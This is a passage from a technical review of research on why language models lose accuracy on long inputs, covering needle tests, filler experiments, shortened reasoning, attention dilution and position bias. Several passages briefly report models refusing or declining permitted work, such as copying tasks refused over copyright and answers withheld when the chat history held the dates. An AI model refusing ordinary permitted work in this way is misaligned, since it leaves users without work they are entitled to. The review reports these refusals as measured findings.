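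The similarity scores make this harder to explain. In the essay haystack, the matching needles had an average similarity of 0.529 to the nearest parts of the text, and the foreign needles 0.368. In the research-paper haystack, the figures were 0.654 and 0.394. The gap was wider among the research papers, where the needle's topic hardly mattered, so resemblance to the surrounding text can't be the whole explanation. Hong and colleagues say two topics are too few for a general conclusion.

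All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences in each haystack than when they left the text in its original order. Shuffling kept the topic, words and length the same but removed the argument. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a needle interrupts the flow of ideas in a coherent essay and should blend into a jumble.

The result appeared in all 18 models, so it is unlikely to come from a quirk of one of them. But they were all tested on the same two collections of text and the same small set of needles, so it may not hold for other material.

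Hong and colleagues' tentative explanation is that the structure of the input may affect how attention works, particularly in long inputs, but they didn't look inside the models to check. Another untested possibility is that a whole paragraph about writing makes a more convincing wrong answer than any of its sentences alone. If so, wrong answers should repeat material from the haystack more often when the text is coherent.

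Nobody seems to have published a replication. *Haystack Engineering* (2025) compares haystacks ordered by a search program's ranking with haystacks in random order, but it rearranges whole documents, so the text within each one stays coherent. NoLiMa can't settle the matter either, because all its haystacks are jumbled snippets. Until someone repeats the experiment with other texts, the result is a reason to doubt that filler is neutral, but a poor basis for advice on how to arrange documents.

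### A full conversation and its relevant parts

Hong and colleagues also used 306 questions from LongMemEval, a test of how well models answer questions about a user's past chats. They tested each model with the whole chat history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version.

The gap was largest for the Claude models, mainly because they declined to answer when they were unsure. For example, when asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking turned off replied that the chat history didn't give the dates, although it did. Thinking improved scores in both conditions, but a gap remained even for the newest models in the study.

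The loss could have begun anywhere between 300 and 113,000 tokens, because no lengths in between were tested. The result therefore doesn't establish a threshold at 100,000 tokens, even though the full histories are slightly longer than that. With the short version, the models also didn't have to find the relevant parts, because people had already done so.

### Copying repeated words

In the last experiment, the model has to copy a text that repeats one word, such as "apple", with a single variant, such as "apples", somewhere in it. This requires neither search nor outside knowledge. The experiment used seven word pairs, in texts of 25 to 10,000 words. Hong and colleagues scored each copy by its edit distance from the original, which is the number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other, adjusted for length. They switched thinking off or set it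 to the minimum.

All the models got worse as the text grew. They were most likely to put the odd word in the right place when it came near the beginning, and they often kept repeating the common word until they reached their output limit. Otherwise the families differed:

| Family | What happened in longer texts |
|---|---|
| Claude | Opus 4 declined most slowly but refused 2.89 percent of the tasks, in some cases citing copyright. The older Sonnet 3.5 did better than newer Claude models up to its output limit of 8,192 tokens. |
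| GPT | GPT-4.1 refused 2.55 percent of the tasks, typically from about 2,500 words. GPT-4 Turbo wrote too many words in shorter texts and too few in longer ones. |
| Gemini | Words that weren't in the input began to appear at around 500 to 750 words, with the most variation from Gemini 2.5 Pro. |
| Qwen | Qwen3-8B made no attempt at 4.21 percent of the tasks. From about 5,000 words it sometimes wrote unrelated text, including a long passage about needing a break. |

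The scores exclude refusals and other replies that didn't attempt the task, so they somewhat overstate the models' reliability. Unlike in the other experiments, the output also grows with the input. Because a model's own output is part of its context, an early mistake can cause later ones, and the decline may come as much from writing long outputs as from reading long inputs.

### Separating the text from its length

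Some of these comparisons isolate the effect of the text from that of length. A shuffled haystack is as long as the original, and adding a distractor lengthens the input by only one sentence, so length can't explain a difference in accuracy. Length also can't explain a difference when two needles vary in their similarity to the question but their haystacks are equally long, though that difference may come from the needle itself.

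Comparing a short haystack with a long one is less conclusive. Hong and colleagues kept the needle and question fixed and added only irrelevant text, so they argue that the size of the input must be the main cause of the decline. But a longer text also contains more sentences that partly fit the question. They checked the ten passages closest to each question to make sure none answered it, which guards against a second correct answer but not against partial matches. NoLiMa has a similar problem, since adding book snippets probably adds characters who might fit a question about who has been to Helsinki.

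Distractors and input length also seem to reinforce each other, since the same distractors lowered accuracy more in longer inputs. Removing misleading passages may therefore help most when the input is long, but that doesn't tell us how much accuracy would still fall, without those passages, as inputs grow. Measuring this requires filler that doesn't resemble evidence, such as the blank space used in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025).

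## What added length does when the task stays the same

A direct test of length adds irrelevant text to a problem that a model can already solve. In *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024), Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg did this with true-or-false questions that each depended on two facts. Average accuracy fell from 92 to 68 percent as the inputs grew to 3,000 tokens. The models tested are long obsolete, and most of the added text was ordinary prose, which could have distracted them. Later experiments have tried to remove the distraction and to check that the models could still find the facts.

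### Copying the evidence as a check

For *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du, Tian and colleagues split each problem into evidence and a question. The evidence came first, the question last, and the filler between them. They used four tasks:

- variable sums, which give the values of 50 variables and ask for the sum of three of them;
- GSM8K, the school maths problems, with worked steps included in the evidence, so that less maths was left to do;
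- MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each;
- HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

In a separate run to check retrieval, the model had to copy out the evidence and the question, and only exact copies counted. This is much stricter than the usual needle test, where one keyword can be enough. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly with 30,000 tokens of essays between the evidence and the question, as many as it did without the essays. Yet its MMLU score fell from 63.2 to 39.0 percent, on a test where guessing would score 25 percent.

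The check is less convincing for some of the other tasks. At the same length, Llama's rate of exact copies on GSM8K fell by 10.1 points and its accuracy by 12.3, so failed retrieval could account for most of the loss in accuracy. Mistral-7B, the other small open model, lost more on copying MMLU problems (28.9 points) than on answering them (20.3). Some of these copies may have failed over a single character, but retrieval still wasn't perfect.

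Also, a perfect copy shows only that the model can find the evidence when told to copy it. The runs that measured accuracy did not include this instruction, and the model may have used the evidence less carefully in them.

One example in the paper does look like a failure to use facts that the model had found. In the problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model restated all of this and worked out that x2 is 100. Three steps later, it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and stopped without solving the problem.

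### From essays to blank space

Du and colleagues then made the filler less and less distracting. They first replaced the essays with whitespace. Next, they moved all the whitespace in front of the evidence, so that the evidence came right before the question. Finally, they put the filler back in the middle but masked it, so that the model could not attend to it.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler.

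| Model and task | Score without filler | Essays | Whitespace | Whitespace before the evidence | Masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variable sums | 96–97 | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 86–88 | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63 | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57 | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |
| Mistral, variable sums | 66–68 | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 | −34.0 |
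| Mistral, GSM8K | 64–71 | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 | −15.1 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54 | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 | −11.8 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 35 | −34.8 | −11.0 | −9.8 | −7.9 |

Whitespace did less harm than essays in every row, so some of the original loss came from the essays' content. On variable sums, replacing the essays with whitespace recovered 37 of the 85 points Llama lost. Moving the evidence next to the question usually reduced the loss further, but both models still did worse on all four tasks than without filler. Llama's loss on MMLU was about the same regardless of the kind of filler or its position.

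Small differences in the table mean little. Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, and Mistral's score on GSM8K without any filler was 70.6 in one experiment and 64.2 in another.

### Filler that the model can't see

The masked condition removes the distraction by setting the filler's attention weights to zero, so all the attention goes to the evidence and the question, as in the short version of the problem. But the position codes still include the masked tokens, so the question is 30,000 positions further from the evidence.

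Under these conditions, Llama's accuracy fell from 97 to 47 percent on variable sums and from 86.1 to 66.5 percent on GSM8K. A misleading passage can't explain these drops, because none was available to the model, and attention spread thinly over a long text can't explain them either. The remaining explanation is the distance itself, which the models may handle badly because of how they were trained.

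The decline was uneven. On variable sums, Llama lost 35 points with 7,500 masked tokens, 24 with 15,000, 70 with 26,250 and 50 with 30,000. The loss at any one length is therefore a poor guide to the steepness of the decline.

Masking increases the distance between evidence and question without changing the text that the model attends to. Adding whitespace before the evidence keeps that distance the same but gives the model thousands of blank tokens to attend to. Llama lost accuracy on all four tasks in both conditions, so "context length alone" in the paper's title seems to cover at least two separate effects.

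Masking is also artificial, since no user sends an input with an invisible gap of 30,000 tokens. Llama did worse with masked filler than with visible whitespace on GSM8K and HumanEval, which suggests that the gap itself may hurt performance.

### How far the result generalises

According to the abstract, performance falls by between 13.9 and 85 percent as inputs grow. Both figures come from the essay experiment and are differences in percentage points. Llama's score on variable sums fell 85 points at 30,000 tokens, from 96 percent to 11, and Mistral's score on MMLU fell 13.9 points at 7,500 tokens. Llama's losses on GSM8K in the same experiment were below this range, at 5.4 points for 7,500 tokens and 12.3 for 30,000. The abstract of the version published in November 2025 gives the same range.

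The range also leaves out most of the results for the three commercial models, which Du and colleagues tested only with whitespace between the evidence and the question. These are the changes at 30,000 tokens:

| Model | Variable sums | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | −7.0 | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.0 | +6.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 |
| Claude | −4.8 | −6.0 | −67.6 | −4.8 |

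GPT-4o and Gemini got every variable sum right at every length. Gemini scored 6 to 9 points higher on GSM8K with filler than without. With one exception, the commercial models lost 7 points or less at this length.

The exception is Claude's result on MMLU, which fell from 82.2 to 14.6 percent. Guessing would score about 25 percent, so Claude probably often replied with something other than the option number that the prompt asked for. The paper doesn't explain the result.

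There are other reasons to be careful with the Claude figures. In the first version of the paper, from October 2025, the model is Claude 3.5 in the table but Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the text. Claude's rows for variable sums and HumanEval are also identical to the last digit. Every other score on variable sums is a whole percentage and these aren't, so the HumanEval row was probably copied into the wrong place. Llama's loss on HumanEval with whitespace also differs between the text and tables (19.4 and 31.7 points).

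Du and colleagues didn't run the copying check on the commercial models because these sometimes refused to recite the evidence in a long input. The evidence that performance drops even when retrieval is good therefore comes from two small open models. It is quite strong for those two, especially for Llama on MMLU, but it gives little reason to expect large drops in a leading 2026 model, since the stronger models of early 2025 lost so little.

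### Reciting the evidence and starting again

If a long input hurts performance even when the model can find the evidence, removing the rest of the input should help. Du and colleagues tried this by first asking the model to recite the relevant passages, then giving it a new prompt with only those passages and the question.

These are Mistral's scores on GSM8K with essays as filler:

| Tokens of filler | 0 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 26,250 |
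|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 70.6 | 49.3 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 35.5 |
| Reciting, then solving | 76.2 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 69.1 | 66.7 |

At 26,250 tokens, the gain from reciting was 31.2 points. About 6 of those points may be unrelated to length, because reciting also helped when there was no filler. The new prompt leaves out the essays, so the method removes distraction along with length, and we can't tell which mattered more.

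The gains were much smaller for GPT-4o on two question-answering tasks from RULER. On one task, they were between 2 and 4 points, with the largest at 32,000 tokens. On the other, the method gained 1.8 points at 4,000 tokens and nothing at 128,000. If length were the main obstacle, we would expect the method to help most with the longest inputs. But the model still has to read the whole input to recite from it, and it may miss passages while reading 128,000 tokens.

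The method's main weakness is that the new prompt no longer contains the answer when the model recites the wrong passages. Du and colleagues left the open models out of the RULER comparison because these failures made the models score lower than they did when answering directly.

### Irrelevant text and shorter thinking

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) examined how much five newer models think before they answer, which none of the experiments above did. It put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, in front of a problem. The problem was complete and came at the very end, so the model didn't have to search the plays for anything.

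The test questions were 400 Olympiad-level maths problems and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The table shows accuracy in percent and the average number of thinking tokens, without and with the plays.

| Model | Maths accuracy | Maths thinking | Science accuracy | Science thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 → 67.8 | 28,771 → 16,415 | 85.1 → 82.1 | 12,364 → 6,939 |
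| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 → 67.0 | 9,240 → 6,252 | 84.1 → 82.6 | 3,638 → 2,047 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.8 → 64.0 | 24,180 → 11,876 | 78.3 → 57.6 | 10,762 → 3,711 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 → 80.3 | 23,090 → 19,879 | 89.6 → 89.6 | 12,927 → 10,922 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 → 70.8 | 29,615 → 23,380 | 81.6 → 78.0 | 11,121 → 7,619 |

Every model thought less in both tests, by between 14 and 66 percent. Accuracy fell in nine of the ten comparisons, mostly by a few points. Gemini's loss of 2.5 points in maths is only ten problems out of 400 and could be chance. (The paper's text puts it at 15 percent, but that figure belongs to a different condition, in which each message contained two problems.)

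The thinking got shorter gradually as filler was added. On MATH-500, an easier set of maths problems, a few hundred tokens of filler shortened Qwen3.5-27B's thinking by 18 percent, and longer filler shortened it by about half. With thinking switched off, the model's answers to the same problems became only 19 percent shorter.

The topic of the filler made little difference. Rodionov and colleagues replaced the plays with Olympiad lemmas and their proofs for two of the models. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.0 percent with the lemmas and 67.8 percent with Shakespeare, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 63.5 percent with the lemmas and 64.0 percent with Shakespeare. Zhang and colleagues got a different result when they put a problem in the middle of other maths problems. In Rodionov's test, the filler was clearly separate from the problem, so the models had no trouble telling which problem to solve.

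Adding the plays lowered accuracy much less on easy problems than on medium and hard ones. Rodionov and colleagues measured this by giving Gemma and GPT-OSS-120B 30 of the Olympiad problems 50 times each, with and without the plays. A short answer may be enough for an easy problem, and thinking less about it saves money.

### Stopping sooner

Most of the missing thinking would have come after the model had found an answer. With filler, Qwen3-32B, an older model, first stated a possible answer on MATH-500 after 698 tokens, compared with 797 without it. It then continued for 1,677 tokens, compared with 2,624. Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma cut this later part by more than half. Much of that part is normally spent checking the answer or trying another method.

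A model might check its work less because its earlier thinking went differently. To rule this out, Rodionov and colleagues took thinking that Qwen3-32B had written with irrelevant filler text in its context and cut off the last 64 tokens. They then had the model generate the next 64 tokens again with no filler, 128 tokens of filler or 16,000 tokens of filler before the problem. The earlier thinking was identical in all three cases. The table shows the percentage of continuations in which the thinking ended or a given word appeared.

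| Filler | Thinking ended | "Wait" | "Alternatively" | "But" | "Maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 11 | 17 | 46 | 23 |
| 128 tokens | 26 | 10 | 11 | 38 | 17 |
| 16,000 tokens | 46 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 9 |

With 16,000 tokens of filler, the model was more than twice as likely to stop as it was without filler, and it used the words that usually introduce a recheck about half as often or less. In one example, the model had just found that 196 has nine divisors. It decided to check once more when there was no filler, but wrote the final answer when there were 16,000 tokens of it.

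The result doesn't hold equally for other models. Qwen3.5-27B finished 3.1 percent of such texts without filler and 11.0 percent with it. Gemma finished 16.1 percent in both cases, even though filler had clearly shortened its thinking. But Gemma stopped sooner when the added text was an earlier exchange with the user, so its behaviour may depend more on the form of the extra text than on its length.

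Qwen3-32B also expressed more confidence. When Rodionov and colleagues asked it to rate unfinished solutions, it gave the top rating to 41.2 percent of them without filler and to 85.4 percent of the same solutions with 16,000 tokens of filler. The gap was much smaller when they asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead of a verbal rating, at 82.1 against 90.2 percent. They also read the model's thinking for signs of confusion and found hardly any. In a few cases the model raised the possibility that a maths problem came from *Coriolanus*, then dropped the idea.

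### Whether shorter thinking causes the errors

Some results suggest that models make more mistakes after irrelevant text because they check their work less, but others suggest that this is only part of the explanation.

Rodionov and colleagues took the models' solutions to the Olympiad problems, written with the plays in the context, and added "Wait, let's check everything again." Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0 to 68.3 percent with the plays still there, and to 71.8 percent with them removed, close to its usual 72.7. Most of Gemma's loss was therefore reversible, but asking for another check wasn't enough to reverse it while the plays remained. Qwen3.5-27B recovered much less, reaching 69.3 percent without the plays, compared with its usual 74.5.

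Telling the models to try as hard as possible had mixed results. Qwen's accuracy with filler rose by 2.7 points, although its reasoning became slightly shorter. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning became 14 percent longer, and its accuracy fell by 2.2 points.

The strongest evidence against the simple explanation, that accuracy falls because models think less, comes from Olmo-3-7B, a small model that the researchers trained further on problems with irrelevant text. The training largely restored the length of its thinking. With 32,000 tokens of earlier, unrelated conversation, it wrote 2,606 thinking tokens on average, compared with 2,869 without any. But its accuracy fell from 96.1 to 89.8 percent, about as much as before the training. A model can apparently learn to think for longer without making its checks any more useful.

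The size of the cut in thinking is also a poor guide to how much accuracy falls. The largest cut in the study, 74 percent, came when Gemini 3 Flash answered a science question after one unrelated exchange, and its accuracy fell by less than one point.

All of these results come from artificial inputs, as Rodionov and colleagues point out. An agent's context is full of old files and tool results that may or may not matter to the current step, whereas the researchers chose Shakespeare because it obviously doesn't matter. These experiments don't show whether agents check their work less as a real session goes on.

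### Copying after reasoning

A model's own thinking may also make facts from the input harder to use. *RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) tested this with a long list of numbered entries, each containing a random string of characters. In the direct version, the prompt gives an entry's number and the model has to return its string. In the other version, the model first has to solve a maths problem whose solution is the entry's number.

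Whitecross and Rahimi tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without thinking. The table shows the percentage of correct strings, averaged over inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. For the last column, they took cases where the model had solved the maths problem correctly and interrupted it just as it began to look up the entry. They then inserted the right number and the exact beginning of the entry, so the model only had to copy the rest.

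| Model | Direct look-up | Look-up after maths | With the entry's beginning supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 27.1 | 40.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.1 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| ProLong-8B | 79.5 | 7.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 | 33.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 82.2 | 47.6 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 72.9 | 53.4 | 52.5 |

Every model did much worse after the maths, although they still solved the maths problems well. Supplying the beginning of the entry helped some models, but none came close to its score on direct look-ups. Between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, all the scores were lower, and no model copied the string correctly in more than 18 percent of the interrupted cases.

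Whitecross and Rahimi call this being "lost in thought", but the effect appeared after quite short reasoning too. Qwen3-8B without thinking wrote only 236 more tokens in the maths version than in the direct one, but scored 35 points lower. R1-Distill wrote almost 2,000 fewer tokens in the maths version and still did worse. The amount of text the model has written therefore can't be the whole cause. Whitecross and Rahimi hypothesise that numbers and phrases from the reasoning act as distractors.

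Part of the gap arose simply because some models often solved the problem and then never tried to look anything up. On the shorter inputs, R1-Distill attempted a look-up in only 41 percent of the cases where it got the maths right. The interrupted runs exclude such cases, so they are better evidence of a failure to copy.

Their remedy is to let the model quote from its context while it reasons. The model writes a marker to open a quotation, and from then on the software permits only text that continues an exact match. If $c$ is the context and $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the tokens quoted so far, the permitted next tokens are

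$$A = \{\, v : c_i, \dots, c_{i+k-1} = r_1, \dots, r_k \text{ and } c_{i+k} = v \text{ for some } i \,\}$$

together with a marker that closes the quotation. Once the model has quoted "2880," from the list, for example, it can continue only with characters that follow "2880," somewhere in the context. It can still quote the wrong passage, but it can't invent one.

Whitecross and Rahimi trained two models to use such quotations, on inputs of at most about 10,000 tokens. On look-ups after maths, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 23.0 to 97.6 percent with short inputs and from 7.5 to 86.3 percent with long ones. Much of the gain came from the training, since a version that learned to quote without the restriction averaged 72.1 percent over all lengths, compared with 92.8 percent for the full method. That version was better than the full method at answering questions from several documents, where an exact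 quotation matters less.

Unlike the method of Du and colleagues, this one keeps the long input and adds to it. For the small models tested, having the needed text close by seems to help a great deal even when the context gets no shorter. But the benefit depends on the model continuing to quote. The Llama version quoted less often at 96,000 and 128,000 tokens, and its accuracy fell too.

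## Why longer inputs lower accuracy

Researchers have proposed five main reasons why accuracy falls as inputs grow. Attention may spread over too many tokens, the model's design may favour certain positions, and training may rarely cover long distances between tokens or rarely require reasoning over long texts. Some newer designs also skip part of the input to save computation. Several of these explanations could be true at once. The best test changes only one part of a model and checks whether accuracy changes. Such tests support the explanations based on spread-out attention and rarely seen distances, but only in small or older open models. The evidence for the other three is less direct, and outsiders can't run these tests on closed models such as Claude or GPT.

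### Attention spread over more tokens

Attention weights add up to 1, so every added token takes a share from the others. Suppose that one token holds the needed fact and its score is $d$ points above the scores of the $n-1$ other tokens, which are all equal. Softmax then gives it the weight

$$a = \frac{e^d}{e^d + n - 1}$$

With a lead of 10 points, the weight is about 0.69 among 10,000 tokens, 0.18 among 100,000 and 0.02 among a million. Researchers call this loss "dilution". To keep the weight at 0.69, the lead has to grow by about 2.3 points (the natural logarithm of 10) each time the text gets ten times longer.

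The weight declines gradually. The text has to become 81 times longer, in this case from about 2,400 tokens to about 198,000, for the weight to drop from 0.9 to 0.1. The length at which it drops also depends on the lead. The weight reaches one half at about 3,000 tokens if the lead is 8, and at about 163,000 if it is 12. Dilution alone therefore gives no reason to expect different models to fail near 100,000 tokens.

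*Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) predicts a sudden collapse once attention is even enough to pass a critical point. But it assumes the critical point instead of deriving it from softmax. It also assumes that attention becomes less concentrated at an exponential rate, whereas in the formula above, ten times as much text reduces the weight at most tenfold.

The formula leaves out most of a real model. Each layer has many attention heads (parallel attention operations), and different heads can pick out different information. One layer can retrieve a fact for the next to use, and training can increase the lead a head gives the right token. A weight of 0.18 may also be enough if the contributions of the unrelated tokens largely cancel out.

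The other tokens also don't all have equal scores. A distractor that scores only one point below the needed token receives as much weight as about 8,100 ordinary tokens. Two such distractors would do more harm than doubling the length of a 10,000-token text. This may partly explain why a few misleading sentences lowered accuracy so much in Chroma's experiments.

### How soon dilution sets in

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that dilution must eventually happen in standard models that use softmax attention. A model has a finite vocabulary, which limits how far apart its attention scores can be. If $\delta$ is the largest possible gap between two scores, no token's weight in a text of $n$ tokens can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$, which shrinks towards zero as the text grows.

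The proof doesn't show whether this matters at the lengths people use. Veličković and colleagues measured the gaps in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, as it read a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The gaps ranged from 2.3 to 14.8 across the heads and averaged 5.7. By the formula, the average gap allows a token at most 7 percent of the attention at 4,000 tokens, while the largest would still allow up to 72 percent at a million. These are upper limits because they assume that every other token has the lowest score, but they suggest that a few heads with large gaps could stay focused on one token at much greater lengths than the rest.

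The team also trained a tiny network with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set and report one of that item's features. The training sets had at most 16 items. The table shows the network's accuracy in percent on larger sets, with ordinary softmax and with a correction that sharpens attention when it is too spread out.

| Items | 16 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
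| Ordinary softmax | 98.6 | 81.3 | 53.8 | 22.6 | 12.4 |
| Sharpened attention | 98.6 | 82.1 | 57.7 | 24.9 | 14.0 |

Accuracy fell gradually, and sharpening recovered less than 4 points at any size. One likely reason is that a larger set contains more items close to the maximum, so the wrong item gets the highest score more often. Sharper attention then puts even more weight on that wrong item. A better correction might recover more, but spread-out attention doesn't seem to explain all the errors, even in this simple network.

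### Scaling attention with length

If a longer text requires a larger lead, a model could multiply all its scores by a number that grows with the length. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) first let a small language model learn a separate multiplier for each length up to 1,024 tokens. The learned values closely followed the logarithm of the length, as the formula would suggest. Nakanishi then multiplied the scores by $s \log n$, where $n$ is the length and each head learns its own $s$. With this change, the needed token's weight rises towards 1 as the text grows, provided its lead before the multiplication is larger than $1/s$.

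Nakanishi trained models with and without this change on texts of 1,024 tokens, then hid seven-digit numbers in longer ones. The standard model found the numbers only in short texts, while the modified one still found them reasonably well in texts about ten times longer than its training texts. At 8,000 tokens, the standard model gave the number almost no attention, while the modified one gave it a great deal. The tested models that gave the number more attention were usually better at retrieving it.

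This is good evidence that dilution can cause retrieval to fail, but part of the difference between the models may come from how each was affected by a change to the position codes. Before the test, Nakanishi changed a setting of these codes by a factor of 50 without further training, which made the standard model perform worse even on short texts.

Later experiments also support length-dependent scaling. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), a fixed multiplier of 1.5 helped a model find planted facts in long inputs, but a multiplier that grew with position helped more. This suggests that the benefit comes partly from adjusting to length, not only from sharper attention. Nakanishi's method also helped with almost every type of position encoding tested in *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025).

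Some widely used models already apply such a correction. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical justification for the logarithmic scaling in Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending context windows. In the paper's simplified model, too little scaling makes all the tokens' vectors point the same way, and too much makes each token attend only to itself. The change between the two is abrupt, but it depends on the strength of the scaling, and the result doesn't identify a length at which real models fail.

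The best rule may depend on the text. Other analyses recommend scaling with the square root of the logarithm, or with its square. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, attribute the disagreement to different assumptions about how many tokens score close to the highest-scoring token. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that a single rule can't suit all heads, because some need sharper attention than others.

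Sharper attention can also make a model worse. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) examined 300 models trained on a letter-memory task. How sharply the models attended to the right position was almost unrelated to how many errors they made. Length-dependent scaling didn't help, and sharpening attention after training lowered performance, because the models were also using information from other positions. The task is very different from reading a long document, but the result suggests that spread-out attention isn't necessarily a fault.

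Diluted attention can't fully explain why longer inputs lower accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy with longer inputs even when the filler was masked so that the model couldn't attend to it.

### Early tokens and recent tokens

Language models use a causal mask, so each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. This gives early tokens more influence, and the effect grows with each layer. For example, if three tokens each divide their attention equally among the tokens they can see, the third token's vector after one layer is an equal mix of all three. But the second token's vector is by then half made up of the first, so after two layers the first token accounts for 61 percent of the third token's vector, the second for 28 percent and the third for only 11 percent. After three layers, the first token's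 share is 79 percent.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that under fairly general conditions the first token's share approaches 100 percent as layers are added. Position codes can work against this by favouring recent tokens. In one common design, the model subtracts $m$ points from a score for each token of distance. Wu and colleagues show that the most influential token after $t$ layers is then about

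$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

tokens back. With $m = 0.1$ and 32 layers, this is about 300 tokens, and with 64 layers it is about 600. A deeper model therefore looks further back, while a stronger penalty pulls its attention towards the end of the text. Rotary codes, the kind that rotates queries and keys, have a similar but much weaker effect.

The team tested this on small networks that looked up labels in a list of eight items. The same item appeared at two positions in the list, and the correct label was at either the earlier or the later one. Deeper networks were more biased toward the earlier position, and position codes reduced this bias. A U-shaped pattern appeared only when the training data usually placed the answer at the start or end of the list, so the design of these networks didn't produce it alone.

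Two later analyses reach a different conclusion by including residual connections, which Wu and colleagues left out of their proof. With these connections, each layer adds its result to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it, so the last token keeps much of its own information. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) calculates that both ends of the input have more influence than the middle even before training and without position codes. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) also derive an influence curve that is often U-shaped, and show that the first token doesn't always come to dominate as layers are added.

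These calculations concern how much a position influences the output, not how accurately a model uses the text there. Chowdhury doesn't claim that the bias is insurmountable. Training may largely overcome it, since GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 did as well in the middle of worked solutions as at the end. The calculations plausibly explain the U-shaped curve in older models. They predict differences between positions but don't explain why a model would suddenly fail at any particular length.

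### Attention sinks

Many attention heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. This token is called an attention sink. Sinks may exist because a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that sinks are useful because they stop the model from mixing information from different tokens too much.

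*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token has an unusually small value vector, so it adds little to the result despite all the attention it receives. A sink therefore doesn't mean that the model uses the start of its input well, and an operator's instructions don't automatically benefit from the attention on the first token of the system prompt.

Attention sinks leave less attention for the rest of the text, but it is unclear whether they contribute to the drop in accuracy on longer inputs. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) argues that losing half the attention to a sink does more harm at a million tokens than at 4,000, because each useful token already has so little. However, a sink that always took half would halve the weight of all the other tokens at any length. *When Attention Sink Emerges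 in Language Models* also found that sinks tended to get weaker in longer inputs.

### Distances that training rarely covers

With rotary position codes, a model has to learn how to handle each distance between tokens from its training texts, which contain far more short distances than long ones. In a text of $L$ tokens, a distance of $i$ occurs $L - i$ times. A text of 2,048 tokens contains 2,047 pairs of neighbouring tokens but only one pair that is 2,047 tokens apart. Over a whole collection of texts $s$ with lengths $|s|$, the count is

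$$f(i) = \sum_{s} \max(|s| - i,\; 0)$$

so a text shorter than $i$ adds nothing.

If every training text were 2,048 tokens long, about 25 percent of the pairs of tokens within a text would be at least 1,024 tokens apart, and 6 percent would be at least 1,536 apart. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured these distances in SlimPajama, a widely used collection of training texts, cut into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens. The shares were even lower, under 20 percent and under 5 percent, because many of the texts are short.

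They then trained two small models from scratch on a trillion tokens each, one with a window of 2,048 tokens and the other with 4,096. They measured effective length as the longest input in which a model could still find at least two of four hidden numbers. The model with the larger window reached 1,400 tokens after training on 400 billion tokens, while the other needed about a trillion. But when each model reached an effective length of 1,280 tokens, it had seen that distance about 100 billion times. This suggests that effective length depends on how often a model has seen a distance in training rather than on the size of its window, though with only two models this is just a correlation.

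### Replacing long distances with familiar ones

An and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from STRING, a remedy that changes a trained model's position codes without retraining it. STRING keeps short distances the same and subtracts about a third of the window's length from long ones. In a window of 128,000 tokens, for example, the model treats a token 100,000 tokens away as if it were about 57,000 away, a distance that was much more common in its training.

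The table shows scores at 128,000 tokens with the original position codes and with STRING. In the first test, the model must find four hidden numbers. The RULER score is an average over 13 tasks, many of them needle tests.

| Model and test | Original codes | STRING |
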